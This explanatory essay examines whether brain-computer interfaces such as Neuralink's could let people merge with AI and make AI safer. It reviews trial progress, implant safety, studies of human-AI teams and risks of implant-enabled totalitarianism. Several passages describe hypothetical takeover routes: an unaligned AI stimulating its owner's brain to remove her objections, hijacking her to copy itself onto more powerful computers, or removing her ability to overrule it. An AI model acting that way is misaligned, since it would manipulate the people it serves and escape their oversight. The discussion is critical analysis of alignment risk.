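In 2017, Musk told Urban that Neuralink would bring its first medical product to market in about four years, and that people with no disability would be able to use the technology in 8 to 10 years. He said the second date depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled people. Naam thought it might be 50 years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability, though he hoped Musk would prove him wrong.

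Regalado objected at the time that medical devices aren't developed at Musk's pace. His example was NeuroPace, whose brain implant for epilepsy had taken 16 years to win approval. If Neuralink, founded in 2016, takes as long, its first product will arrive in 2032.

So far Regalado's comparison has held up better than Musk's forecasts. The four years ended in 2021, nearly three years before Neuralink put its first implant in a person. Wu (2025), in *马斯克:2026年将“大规模生产”脑机接口设备*, reported that 12 people had received one by September 2025, and that Musk was promising high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. By November 2026 there were more than 30 participants, which is fast growth for a clinical trial but far from the billions of users in premise 6.

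*Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reported that month that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Neuralink calls the trial LINK and describes it as the first US trial of its kind for an implantable BCI. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, and *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) explains that even a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it. The company didn't say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. Musk's 8 to 10 years will be up in the spring of 2027, and nobody can yet buy the device for any purpose.

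Healthy people will also need better evidence of safety than patients do, because they have less to gain. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, devices that changed over time, and people who lost abilities they had come to depend on. The patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and researchers had not followed them consistently for long enough. Tu concludes that doctors should not yet treat any type of implanted BCI as generally safe.

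Surgeons also still have to open the skull, which Neuralink's founders had hoped to avoid. Vance reports that a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew the implant's threads into his brain. Musk now says the threads will pass through the brain's tough outer membrane, so surgeons will no longer have to cut it away. That should make the operation simpler.

AI is improving from month to month. In the CCTV interview that Chen reproduces, Musk said that his AI business releases a new model roughly every month or two and that the pace of the field makes him dizzy. In 2017 he rejected genetics as too slow because people take twenty years to grow up. By that standard, implants now look too slow as well. A pivotal trial for people with ALS is an important medical step, but several more would have to follow before healthy people could have even today's implant,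 which sends information out of the brain at about the speed of a computer mouse.

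## Whether merging would make AI safer

Musk thinks people would be safe if they had a whole-brain interface that made them say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that if anyone who wanted to could become an "AI-human symbiote", this would "solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI collectively". The control problem is how to ensure that an AI smarter than people keeps doing what people want.

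### Who would be in control

An architect merged with an AI might leave it nearly all the thinking behind a new hospital, contributing only a wish for daylight in the wards and her approval of the finished design. If the design reliably serves her wishes, that is because the AI is aligned with her, even though her brain is much slower and less capable. Otherwise, she is approving plans she can't check, and doing so inside her own head hardly helps. Her cortex still has to control the AI, and connecting the two doesn't explain how it could.

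Musk answers with his comparison to the limbic system, which is older and far less intelligent than the cortex but still sets many of the cortex's goals. People use their intelligence to find food, company and comfort, and perhaps an AI would serve the cortex in the same way. But people also use their intelligence to get around the limbic system. A nervous flyer who wants to travel takes a sedative before boarding to remove the fear. An AI that could stimulate its owner's brain might remove her objections in a similar way.

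niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser with different goals from the cortex.

### What a faster connection would change

niplav listed some forms that merging could take. A person's brain could supply the AI's values by rating the outcomes it proposes. The person could do part of the AI's thinking, such as the long-term planning, or could overrule its decisions directly. niplav concludes that most of these amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate outcomes, inspect a neural network or veto a plan. If nobody knows which ratings and vetoes would make an AI safe, supplying them faster won't make it much safer.

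Making humans faster would still help for a while. niplav's example is an implant that makes a human supervisor twice as fast or twice as clever, an advantage that disappears once the AI is twice as capable. More generally, a *k*-fold gain lasts for log₂ *k* doublings of the AI's capability, so a twofold gain lasts for one doubling and a thousandfold gain for about ten. Capability has no agreed unit, so this is only an illustration, but if each doubling took a year, a thousandfold gain would last about a decade. The finding that people express only about 10 bits per second suggests that the real gain would be much closer to twofold. Musk's claim that more bandwidth is "directionally correct" may be true in the limited sense that it would give people some extra time to solve alignment.

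However, an implant that can write to the brain also gives an unaligned AI a new way to do harm. People evolved among others who tried to manipulate them by talking, so they have some defences against speech. niplav sees no reason to expect similar defences against signals delivered straight to the neurons. An AI with this access might take control of the implant's owner and use her to set up copies of itself on more powerful computers. Fortune (2022) likewise pointed out that superintelligent machines could use a two-way implant to control people as easily as people could use it to control the machines. A read-only implant would avoid this danger, but it couldn't deliver the AI's thoughts to its owner as her own, as premise 5 requires.

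The AI might also have a motive to remove her influence. If it is trying to achieve a goal as fully as possible, it will do better if nobody can change the goal or block its actions, and a merged human could do both. niplav explicitly assumes that AI systems are maximisers of this kind. An AI with more modest aims might tolerate interference. But Musk can't easily reject the assumption, because he told Urban that he was worried about AIs with "optimization functions" contrary to humanity's interests.

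Both of these dangers go away if the AI is already aligned with its owner, because it wouldn't try to hijack her and would leave her able to overrule it, though hackers could still use the implant. But then she is safe because of the alignment rather than the implant. Merging would let her explain what she wants more easily, correct misunderstandings sooner and take a larger part in what the AI does for her. These are good reasons to want an implant, but they address Musk's fear that people will be left behind much better than his fear that AI will turn on them.

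*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes building loyalty into AI systems that interpret brain signals by giving them fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, backed by legislation and outside oversight. It warns that without such safeguards, brain interfaces could undermine people's autonomy and mental privacy.

Merging is most likely to make AI safer if the AI is mostly aligned but sometimes gets things wrong. niplav allows that someone with an implant might follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it is trying to hide something. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly argued in 2023 for coupling people and AI more closely, because someone who gives feedback at every step has less need to hand the planning over to the AI, which then has less opportunity to do something nobody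 wanted. Both ideas require the person to keep up with the AI.

### Whether the human part would last

A 2017 article in The Conversation doubted that people could keep up with AI for long. At first, a human brain might fill in gaps by making the nuanced decisions that software handles badly. Suppose an airport security officer has an implant that scans thousands of faces a day. Such software can mistake a person for a bicycle after someone alters less than 1% of the picture, a mistake she wouldn't make. But as the software improves, there is less reason to include her.

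niplav adds that once the AI is better than people at most of a task, the human becomes the bottleneck. The AI has to wait for her and translate its increasingly alien ideas into concepts she can understand. A rival that leaves the human out can get more done.

This objection is especially a problem for Musk because it follows from his own first premise. If economic competition makes superintelligent AI inevitable, it will also reward whoever removes the slow human from a merged human-AI pair.

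Researchers have measured how well people work with AI through screens, but not through implants. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. They report results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The results varied widely, and the human checks on the AI agents' work were small.

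The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that those earlier results depended on which partner was better. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but adding the human made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. If this pattern continues, people will become more of a hindrance as AI improves.

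In one medical experiment, AI improved doctors' scores, but they still did worse than many AI systems working alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American generalist doctors to write treatment plans for cases that other doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had already rated the possible actions, and the scoring gave more weight to mistakes that could do more harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised trial from this year, in which AI helped doctors make diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

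The doctors in the treatment-plan experiment often left out good advice that the AI had given them. Those who used the AI averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better score, so slow typing does not seem to have been the main problem. The doctors did have something to contribute. Wu and colleagues found that adding the missing advice to the doctors' plans would have produced better results than either the doctors or the AI achieved.

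At level 3 of Naam's scale, where people can't tell downloaded facts from their own memories, an implant might stop a doctor from ignoring an AI's advice because she would no longer recognise it as advice. This is worrying because she would then accept the AI's mistakes just as readily. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI divided the work between them. The experiments can't establish that the division caused the improvement, but dividing the work is closer to having a good colleague than to merging.

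### A billion Supermen

Musk told Urban that he fears a world with only one Superman, who "also has the personality of Hitler", and premise 6 is his remedy. But surgeons can't give everyone an implant on the same day, so the first people to merge would have a head start. niplav thinks that if anyone tried to make people superintelligent, a small group would probably become superintelligent first and might become "drunk with power".

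Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of *Human Compatible*, told Anna Zagórna in 2020 that if such enhancements work, everyone will have to get them or become a second-class person. A balance of power would therefore require nearly everyone to get access quickly. It would also require many independent suppliers, because if the AI runs in a few companies' data centres, those companies could withdraw or alter the enhanced abilities of a billion people.

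Even equal access to AI might not keep people safe. Superman can survive a punch from another Superman, but people with powerful AI would still have ordinary bodies. If a billion people merged with AI and one in ten million of them wanted to commit mass murder, the rest would have to stop all 100. Spreading the power makes people less safe if AI makes it easier to design a deadly virus than to protect everyone from it, though it could help if defence turns out to be easier than attack.

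In the Wait But Why essay, Urban compared early AI to a magic wand and conceded that a laboratory that published its discoveries would also help "bad guys" make one. He thought competition among thousands of wand-makers would still be safer than a single all-powerful sorcerer. Competition is a reasonable bet against monopoly, but it does little about an AI that can kill millions before anyone responds. Urban also expected that AI would be harder to lose control of if it were widely distributed and had varied goals, but variety alone doesn't align any of those goals with human interests.

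Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could concentrate power instead, by making global totalitarianism more likely to last. Ordinary surveillance can't reveal what a careful dissident is thinking, but an implant that decodes intentions and emotions might. An implant that stimulates the brain could punish disloyal thoughts as they occur, or prevent them. Dictatorships often end in uprisings or coups, but a state that controlled its citizens' implants would face little risk of either, and nuclear weapons could protect it from invasion. Democracies would still occasionally collapse into dictatorships, which would then be permanent.

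In 2020 Rafferty put a rough number on this risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

70% × 30% × 5% × 90% × 90% ≈ 0.85%

Rafferty considered five steps by which brain-computer interfaces could lead to permanent global totalitarianism: companies develop the technology and it becomes popular, some states use it to control their populations, totalitarianism spreads around the world, it reaches everyone, and it lasts indefinitely. Less cautious guesses put the chance of all five at 5.4%. The guesses concern politics a century ahead, and Rafferty meant them to be right only to within a factor of ten.

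Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might gladly accept a 1% risk of permanent dictatorship if merging would prevent that destruction. But premise 6 requires the kind of implant that Rafferty fears, one that can both read from and write to the brain and is cheap enough for almost everyone to have. Regulators could reduce the danger by permitting only read-only implants, or only medical ones, but that would also rule out merging.

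### Teaching AI what people value

Long, adapting an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg, divides the ways BCIs might help with AI into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Enhancement means making people cleverer, which might help them solve alignment. niplav objects that the people trying to make AI more powerful could have the same implants. A company might avoid this by supplying only alignment researchers, but then it would withhold implants from the billions of people in premise 6. Long says merging seems quite unpopular among people who work on AI safety.

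Alignment aid is the most promising of the three. AI systems learn about people mainly from what people write and do, which leaves out most of what goes on in their heads. If a volunteer answered questions on a computer, a BCI could also record how her brain responded to each one. Long, who credits most of the ideas to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, suggests several uses for the recordings. Developers could train an AI to imitate her brain activity as well as her answers, in the hope that it would think more like a human. They could replace a simple yes or no with a richer signal of what she approved of. Or they could use the recordings to narrow down what her values might be.

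This approach avoids several of the problems with merging. The device only has to read from the brain, so it gives the AI no direct way to control anyone, and Long thinks equipment worn outside the skull might be enough. The ten-bit limit is also less of an obstacle, because the volunteer doesn't have to put her reactions into words. But she hasn't endorsed those reactions, and researchers would have to interpret them by comparing them with what people say they feel. It's unclear whether the result would be much better than asking her for a score from 1 to 10.

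More data could even do harm. Some AI designs defer to people because the AI is uncertain what they want. A commenter on Long's post warned that such an AI may stop deferring to someone once it can predict her accurately. Brain data would be useful only if the AI were designed to remain correctable as it learned more.

Others have since taken up the idea, in work where the AI learns about people while remaining separate from them. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests searching a very large collection of brain recordings for human values, in a form that developers could use to steer an AI. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* summarises a talk by a second group that year, which acknowledged limited access to human data, limited funding and a lack of testable hypotheses. The podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* features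 Thorsten Zander, who co-founded a company in the field and works on devices that read a user's mental state without surgery. Its premise is that AI could understand what people value much better with access to their brain signals.

### Other directions

Musk asks why anyone would go in any other direction. One answer is that the same money and talent might do more good elsewhere. niplav thinks BCI research probably helps with AI safety, and after collecting the arguments valued it about one and a half times as highly as before. But niplav expects more from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and proposes it as the standard other approaches should have to beat. This 2021 comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't affect the medical case for implants.

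The other answer is that premise 1 is hard to reconcile with premise 4. If nobody can slow AI down, the implants will probably arrive too late. If people can slow it down for long enough to develop a whole-brain interface, test it and implant it in billions of people, they could use those years to work on alignment directly, and nobody would need an operation. Russell told Zagórna that he understood merging as a defensive strategy, but that if people need brain surgery to survive a technology they built themselves, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".
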